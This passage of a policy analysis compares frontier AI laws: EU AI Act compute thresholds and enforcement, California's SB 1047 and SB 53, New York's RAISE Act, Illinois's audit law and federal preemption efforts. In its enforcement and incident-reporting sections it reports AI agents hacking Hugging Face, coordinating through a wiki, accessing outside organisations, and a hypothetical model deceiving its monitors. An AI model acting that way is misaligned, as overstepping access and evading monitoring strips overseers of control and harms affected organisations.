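France and Germany wanted a higher line to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, an article for the news service MLex. France had a clear interest because the only EU developer on Epoch's June 2025 list is Mistral, a Paris company with two models at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. A line at 10^26 would have excluded 23 of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, including both of Mistral's, and left only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.

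Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows rebuttal, so presumably they wanted a fuller or easier procedure. The two proposals complement each other, because a presumption set somewhat too low does less harm if companies can easily rebut it when it doesn't fit.

A higher line would not have kept the number of covered models down for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 if trends continued, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. If the Commission had moved the line to 10^26 in mid-2025, it could have expected roughly as many models above the new line within two years as there had been above the old one. The same projection puts more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030.

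There is also an argument for a lower line. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and Epoch AI cites estimates of the gain that range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a developer could match the original GPT-4 three years later with between 1.4 × 10^23 and 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's line. If an ability was dangerous in 2023, it is no safer in a cheaper model. (Defences may have improved in the meantime, but that depends on the danger.)

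The disagreement is therefore partly about what the upper tier is for. The threshold has to rise with the frontier if the tier should cover the frontier, but should probably fall if the tier should cover every model that can do a certain kind of harm. Article 51 supports both readings. It provides for amending the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", which favours a higher figure, but the first reason it gives for amending them is algorithmic improvement, which lets smaller training runs produce the same abilities.

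The Commission can amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025 it promised to brief member states' representatives on its plans at the AI Board meeting on 18 September. No amendment followed that autumn. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments were still asking for an update and the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models seemed likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

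By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no change, and the presumption still began at 10^25. The AI Board had discussed recent technical developments on 18 November, but the Commission's summary of the meeting, as relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), mentions no new threshold. Until the Commission decides, a company in Halden's position must either pay for evaluations it may not need or risk not having them ready if it does.

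### Is systemic risk too vague a concept?

Carey sees a more basic problem than an outdated threshold, arguing that the concept of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it resolves. The term is best known from finance, where it means the risk that one institution's failure will bring down others connected to it. Financial regulators can study past crises, such as the one in 2008, and trace how losses spread. The AI Act extends the term to harms outside any such network, including damage to democratic processes and deeper inequality. There is much less evidence about how, or how often, a model would cause these harms.

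Writing uncertain science into law can also preserve a mistake. Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape because scientists thought this would prevent overfishing. Experts later questioned catching the large fish instead, since those were the most likely to produce more large fish, but by then the earlier theory had been written into law.

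Carey calls the Act's thresholds empty formulas, a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because a company can't learn from them which risks the law is meant to prevent. Developers help decide which risks count, since they took part in drafting the code of practice and carry out the risk assessments themselves. Carey expects these assessments to favour dangers that engineers can measure. The third draft of the code listed risks that every provider in the upper tier must consider, but it put risks to fundamental rights in a separate list for "potential consideration".

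Carey also objects that the duties don't extend to products built on the model. A company that builds a chatbot on a model with systemic risk may have to do little more than label the output as artificial, even though any harm would reach people through the chatbot. Carey concedes that extending the duties to such companies would burden many small firms.

The Commission's guidelines came out a month before this article, but they contain the outline of a reply to it. A presumption and guidance on estimating compute give companies a starting point for working out whether they are covered. The Act's recitals describe the compute figure as an initial threshold that is expected to change.

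The Commission has the better argument about who is covered. A developer can estimate compute before training, although Carey writes that the compute threshold provides no certainty in advance. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so the Act does not assume that they are harmless, contrary to what Carey suggests. Carey's criticism is much stronger on duties. Halden may know that its model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and still not know whether to spend its safety budget on tests for biological weapons or for election manipulation, or how small the remaining risk has to be. The code of practice reduces this uncertainty for companies that choose to follow it.

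### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office depended on providers' cooperation. It now has four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026) sets out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
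| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can get access to source code and appoint independent experts from the scientific panel to run an evaluation, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company also risks a fine for giving misleading answers or refusing access, even if its model is otherwise lawful. Before the Commission issues an order under Article 93, it normally talks to the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. These talks give the company a chance to learn what the Commission considers adequate.

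The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Thirty-six people is about one for each model on Epoch's 2025 list, but would be far too few to examine a hundred or more models closely. The office has some outside help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

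The Commission first used its powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The requests were a preliminary step that might lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

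It is less certain that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Some reports named them, but Virkkunen said the Commission had written to only some providers because it was already in close contact with others. In mid-September, Cornelißen noted that the Commission had still not said whether either company had received a formal request.

The Commission was speaking more sharply by 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". OpenAI had also filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the agents for weeks before the company publicly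 confirmed the incident. A decision on that report would give other providers their first indication of how long they may wait before reporting.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. One request concerned the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, and the other an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. In November the Commission asked both companies for more. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

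None of this has tested the 10^25 line, because nobody seriously doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic are above it. A dispute is more likely over a developer that reports a figure just below it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Outside estimates that are off by a factor of two would not expose a company that understated its compute by 20 percent, so the AI Office would have to demand the training records.

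## California, New York and Illinois: narrow laws for the largest developers

Three American states have passed laws aimed only at frontier developers. All three set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws require much less of developers than the bill that began the debate, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

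### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost.

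The bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If a dollar buys twice as many, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million, and the bill would have covered only models above 2 × 10^26. The cost threshold would therefore have protected companies with small budgets even as computing became cheaper. But a developer near the threshold would have had to estimate a market price as well as a number of operations. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, but according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it could not have changed the dollar amounts.

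A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. If it used fewer operations, the result was normally a "derivative", and the original developer had to guard against the dangers of derivatives as well as its own model. This was a heavy responsibility for developers of open-weight models, who cannot see what other people do with their copies. The campaign for the bill argued on its website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could still release a covered model openly after testing it and reaching a reasonable conclusion about its safety.

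The definition of a derivative also seems to have contained a drafting error. Its clause on fine-tuned copies applied to fine-tuning that used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost *more* than $10 million. Taken literally, the clause did not cover a customer who spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The developer also had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and could not release a model that posed such a risk. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and "other grave harms" of comparable severity. If a violation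 caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for later violations.

Opponents called these duties too vague because a developer could not tell from the bill how much testing was reasonable or how small a risk had to be, and might find out only in court. The blogger thezvi replied in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and does not require a developer to prove anything or to prevent every harm. But a familiar standard helps people plan mainly because courts have already applied it to similar conduct. Courts have judged the care taken by drivers and surgeons for generations, but they had no comparable body of cases about frontier developers. The bill gave some guidance by listing relevant considerations, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those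 of its rivals.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the technology industry lobbied intensely against SB 1047. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered, rather than to the supposed vagueness of its duties. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

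Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and thought a state law might well be justified if Congress failed to act. But he wanted the law to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the veto a setback for those who believe that AI developers need oversight, Courthouse News reported. The bill's campaigners had always presented its narrow coverage as an advantage, since the vast majority of startups, and every company that only built applications, would have had few or no new duties. In a second post, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued against regulating uses instead, because a state has no practical way to enforce limits on what people do with a dangerous system once a developer has built it.

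Newsom's two main objections are hard to satisfy together. A law that covered small but dangerous models would reach many of the companies whose innovation he wanted to protect. His complaint about basic functions is also weaker than it seems, because the same model can summarise an email and explain how to grow a pathogen, and the bill's safeguards concerned the most harmful things a model could do. His argument about evidence was stronger, because in 2024 nobody could show that the danger began at 10^26 operations rather than at half or twice as many.

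### The California Report on thresholds

Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts to study frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, does not argue for or against any particular bill. In its chapter on scope, Bommasani and colleagues see two weaknesses in all thresholds. Most risks increase gradually, while a threshold divides developers sharply into two groups. Thresholds also favour whatever can be measured, even if the underlying risk can't be. Lawmakers therefore have to compromise between the property that calls for scrutiny and a number a regulator can check.

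Bommasani and colleagues group the possible measures by whether they describe the developer, the resources used to make the model (including compute), the model's performance in tests, or its effects once people use it. Each has precedents in other fields. American workplace rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records, and product safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. By default, they advise choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups might use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent a particular kind of misuse might use tests of the relevant ability.

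California's legislature wrote SB 53 to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It used compute to identify those models and revenue to identify those companies.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. He presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

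The Act applies only to foundation models, its term for general-purpose models. Its text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". This wording is no more precise than the EU's, but the imprecision matters less because almost every developer training a model on this scale knows whether it is meant to be general. A weather model would fall outside the definition however much compute its developer used. The Act also defines an AI *model* as a "machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, which is close to the OECD's definition of an AI *system*, so it does not distinguish between models and systems as the EU does.

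A foundation model is a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. The Act does not mention computation used to generate artificial training data, which the EU counts for its upper tier. But it also does not say that its list of what the total "shall include" is complete, so a cautious developer would count that computation.

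The rule is harder to apply when two companies train the same model. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. The result could be a frontier model with no frontier developer, unless a court counts the first company's computing towards the second's total. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, so a company that uses 4 × 10^25 operations to alter somebody else's frontier model probably has no duties under SB 53.

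The phrase "intends to use" makes coverage easier to predict for companies that train their own models, because a developer that plans a training run of more than 10^26 operations can tell that it is covered from the start of the run.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company can read this figure from its accounts. If its sales grow from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it becomes large on 1 January 2028. Because affiliates count, a laboratory with almost no sales is large if a big retailer controls it. An independent laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little is not large, although the Act is meant to reach "well-resourced" developers.

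### Rules that the developer writes

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

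The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing its approach to ten topics. These include how it decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, reduces the risk, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages dangers from using models internally. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU is still debating whether its law covers unreleased models, but California's framework duty expressly includes their internal use.

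SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind. But it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, requires no particular test, and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The developer makes those decisions in its framework, and the state can fine it for failing to comply with that framework.

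This moves much of the uncertainty from the statute to the company's document. SB 1047 would have left a developer to guess what a court would consider reasonable, while SB 53 lets the developer specify this itself in writing. In Kaplow's terms, the company rather than the legislature turns a broad standard into rules before anyone acts, and it can revise those rules as its models change without waiting for an amendment to the law.

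The uncertainty returns if a company writes its framework vaguely. Suppose a company promises outside testing before every "major release", then releases an update that is much better at writing code. The company may think the update is minor, while the state's attorney general thinks it is major and sues. A promise to test every model trained with more than twice its predecessor's compute would have avoided the dispute. But a precise promise is easier to break, so a company's lawyer might prefer to promise very little. SB 53 limits this tactic by listing the topics a framework must cover and requiring companies to publish their frameworks, which lets outsiders compare one company's promises with another's.

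A company can also change a promise it finds inconvenient. It must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but the Act does not require it to wait before relying on the new version. A developer could drop a test from its framework on Monday and release the model on Wednesday, and the public might not see the explanation until the following month. This makes the rules more predictable for the developer but less so for people who relied on the original promise.

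Companies have less freedom to write their own rules for incident reporting, but the definition of a critical safety incident leaves room for argument. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so only the part about deception could plausibly apply. OpenAI could dispute whether the agents had deceived it and whether the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely.

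The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to *large* frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties to publish and report, but they do not risk this fine for breaching them.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. It must also align with federal definitions where these fit the Act's purposes. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold directly. Developers therefore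 face less risk of sudden changes, but the threshold is more likely to become outdated.

### How New York moved towards California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The Act borrowed more from SB 1047 than SB 53 did. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a developer counted as large if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The Act also covered a smaller model trained to have capabilities similar or equivalent to a larger one's, if its compute cost more than $5 million. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

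Governor Kathy Hochul thought New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in the words of a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to adopt much of California's text and keep some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

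The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this change as narrowing the group. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on frontier models but had only $20 million in sales would have counted as a large developer under the first version, but does not under the second. Revenue is easier to verify, but spending is a better sign that a developer can afford safety work.

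The amendment also removed the $5 million threshold for smaller models. Under the amended Act, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable it is.

The amended Act follows California's law closely, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes a few important differences. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how it approaches them. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must also pay a share of the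 office's costs. The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so customers can see which companies consider themselves covered.

New York's office can also make rules to implement the Act and add reporting or publication requirements. It could help developers by explaining what "in detail" means. But because the office can add requirements, developers cannot learn all their future duties from the statute. The office probably cannot change the compute or revenue thresholds, because the legislature fixed both in the Act's definitions.

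### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Its thresholds match those of the other two states. The companies it covers include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond California and New York.

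An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law has no such requirement. A committee of the California State Assembly explained that the 2030 date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

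The auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework and transparency duties. If a developer has set a high threshold for dangerous capabilities, the auditor can find that the developer followed its framework without judging whether the threshold was sensible. The audit is more useful where wording is ambiguous, because an auditor who reads "major release" differently from the company may raise the problem before an attorney general does. But auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are much less settled for frontier safety than for company accounts. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to write binding audit rules.

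The Illinois Act also leaves unclear when the transparency report is first due. It delays the framework and the audit until 2028 but gives no start date for the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions a delay only for the framework and the audit, which suggests that the report is due from 2027. If so, the report would have to include assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. Large developers can avoid most of this difficulty by using the framework they already have under California's law.

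### Complying in all three states

The table compares the duties of a large frontier developer under the three statutes.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Express exemption for universities | No | Academic AI research at accredited New York colleges | No |
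| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | California's wording, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
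| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

All three states also require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer can comply with most duties in all three states by meeting the strictest version of each. It can write one framework in the detail that New York requires, and publish one transparency report with its risk summaries in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. For summaries of internal risks, it can use the default schedule of every three months, because New York and Illinois must agree to any other schedule, while California lets the developer set a different reasonable one itself.

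Incident reports need more care because the deadlines differ. Suppose engineers discover at nine on Monday, 1 March 2027 that a model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that clearly counts as a critical safety incident. Illinois requires a report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general by nine on Thursday. California allows until 16 March. New York's 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company might argue under New York's law that it made no determination until its lawyers had finished investigating, but Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. The safe course is to report to all the authorities by nine on Thursday and amend the reports later, which all three laws allow.

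Some compliance work cannot be shared across the three states. A developer has to file separate disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, pay towards both states' offices, and hire an auditor for Illinois. The three attorneys general may also interpret the same framework differently. If a company repeatedly broke one promise in its framework, and all three states treated this as a later violation, the combined maximum penalty would be $7 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 1.4 percent of revenue, less than half the EU's 3 percent maximum. It would be a much smaller share of revenue for the largest developers.

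Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a de facto national standard, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. On coverage, the first view is clearly right at present, because the same thresholds apply in all three states. The laws could diverge as the states revise them. California will receive its first recommendations on definitions by January 2027, while New York and Illinois expect their first reports on possible updates one and two years later, respectively. If California raised its compute threshold and the others did not, a developer whose training compute fell between the old and new thresholds would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. Congress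 could also displace all three laws.

### Is transparency enough?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, approves of the states' general approach. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), he calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. The frameworks support his argument, since a developer can add a test for a new danger in a week, while changing a list of tests in a statute would require an amendment. But a company that decides a test is too expensive can remove it almost as quickly, which weakens his argument.

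Critics of transparency rules think companies can publish information instead of making real changes, a practice some scholars call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure alone neither repairs harm nor guarantees accountability. They answer that journalists, researchers and governments can use what companies publish to hold them to account, especially if the state has a plan for acting on the information. Under the enacted laws, state offices will review incident reports, and Illinois will have auditors, but none of the three laws lets an official stop a release because the risk is too high. A company could disclose that its model substantially increases the risk of a biological attack and still lawfully release it under these Acts, as long as its framework permitted the release and its statements were accurate.

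Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 criticized the bill as too narrow because it ignored small models. That criticism applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 also ignores small models, and unlike SB 1047 it has no threshold for companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. Its narrow scope is easier to defend because its duties are lighter. California now requires the covered companies mainly to publish and report, and does not promise that other models are safe. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

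## The United States Congress: which law will apply

A large developer in San Francisco can tell from its accounts and training records that California's SB 53 applies to it, but not how long those rules will last. Congress could replace them with a federal law and has been arguing since 2025 about whether to do so. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, but several proposals would have changed the developer's duties, who enforces them and the penalties for breaching them.

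### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the three state laws began as a federal one. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make companies report to the Commerce Department on models above that threshold. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in about twelve days at full theoretical speed.

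Training GPT-4 had taken only about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Grok-3, the first model above the threshold by Epoch AI's published estimates, came out the following month.

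The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. The number survived because state legislators had adopted it, and a president can cancel a predecessor's order but not a state statute.

### Attempts to displace state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute that expressly bars the states from regulating a subject. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes preemption from a moratorium, which pauses the states' authority without permanently nullifying their laws or requiring a federal standard in their place. Under a moratorium, a developer might have no frontier AI rules to follow for several years and then face the old state rules again.

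Congress first tried a moratorium in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so later attempts were likely to need support from both parties.

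In November Republican leaders were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, and they hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). By early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had given up on that plan, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. The article blamed the failure of both attempts on the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws.

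Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, notes that it was controversial even among Republicans. The order could not displace any state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order was signed. The order added the risk that a developer would spend money complying with a state law and a judge would then strike it down.

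### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Days earlier, Trump had signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp in CQ-Roll Call.

Unlike the 2025 attempts, the draft offered a federal standard in exchange for preemption. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), which relies on an analysis by the law firm Taft, reports that the heaviest duties fell on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have had to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the federal government. Most deployers, meaning companies that use AI or build it into their products without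 training a frontier model, had no direct duties. Taft still expected some of the burden to reach them, because developers and large customers would write the new requirements into contracts.

The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it. The time limit made the draft easier for supporters of state laws to accept, but it would also have left developers unsure whether states could regulate model development after the three years ended.

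### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

In July the sponsors turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It uses the same compute threshold as the states and almost the same definition of a foundation model. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training such a model. The bill adds two higher tiers, and companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

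| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register; report risks from internal use |
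| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The bill's spending test changes which companies count as large. A laboratory with $400 million in yearly AI spending and $20 million in yearly revenue spends $1.2 billion and takes in $60 million over three years. That makes it large under the bill but not under the state laws, which require $500 million in yearly revenue. A software company with one frontier model, $600 million in yearly revenue and $200 million in yearly AI spending is large under all three state laws but not under the bill. A laboratory with no revenue is not large under the bill or the state laws.

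Spending is harder to calculate than revenue. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, securing or evaluating any AI, so a company must include what it spends on spam filters as well as on frontier models. It must also repeat the calculation on the first day of every month.

Companies would have to include their affiliates' figures, but the definition of an affiliate mentions only companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, it omits a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, but if the wording became law, a small laboratory with a rich parent could not be sure which tier it belonged to.

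### Who could move the thresholds

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could only raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Raising a threshold could release some companies from their duties, but only Congress could extend the law to more companies by lowering one.

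This predictability makes the law less flexible. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the developers who pose catastrophic risk, and to take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but if a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the Under Secretary would have no power to bring it under the Act.

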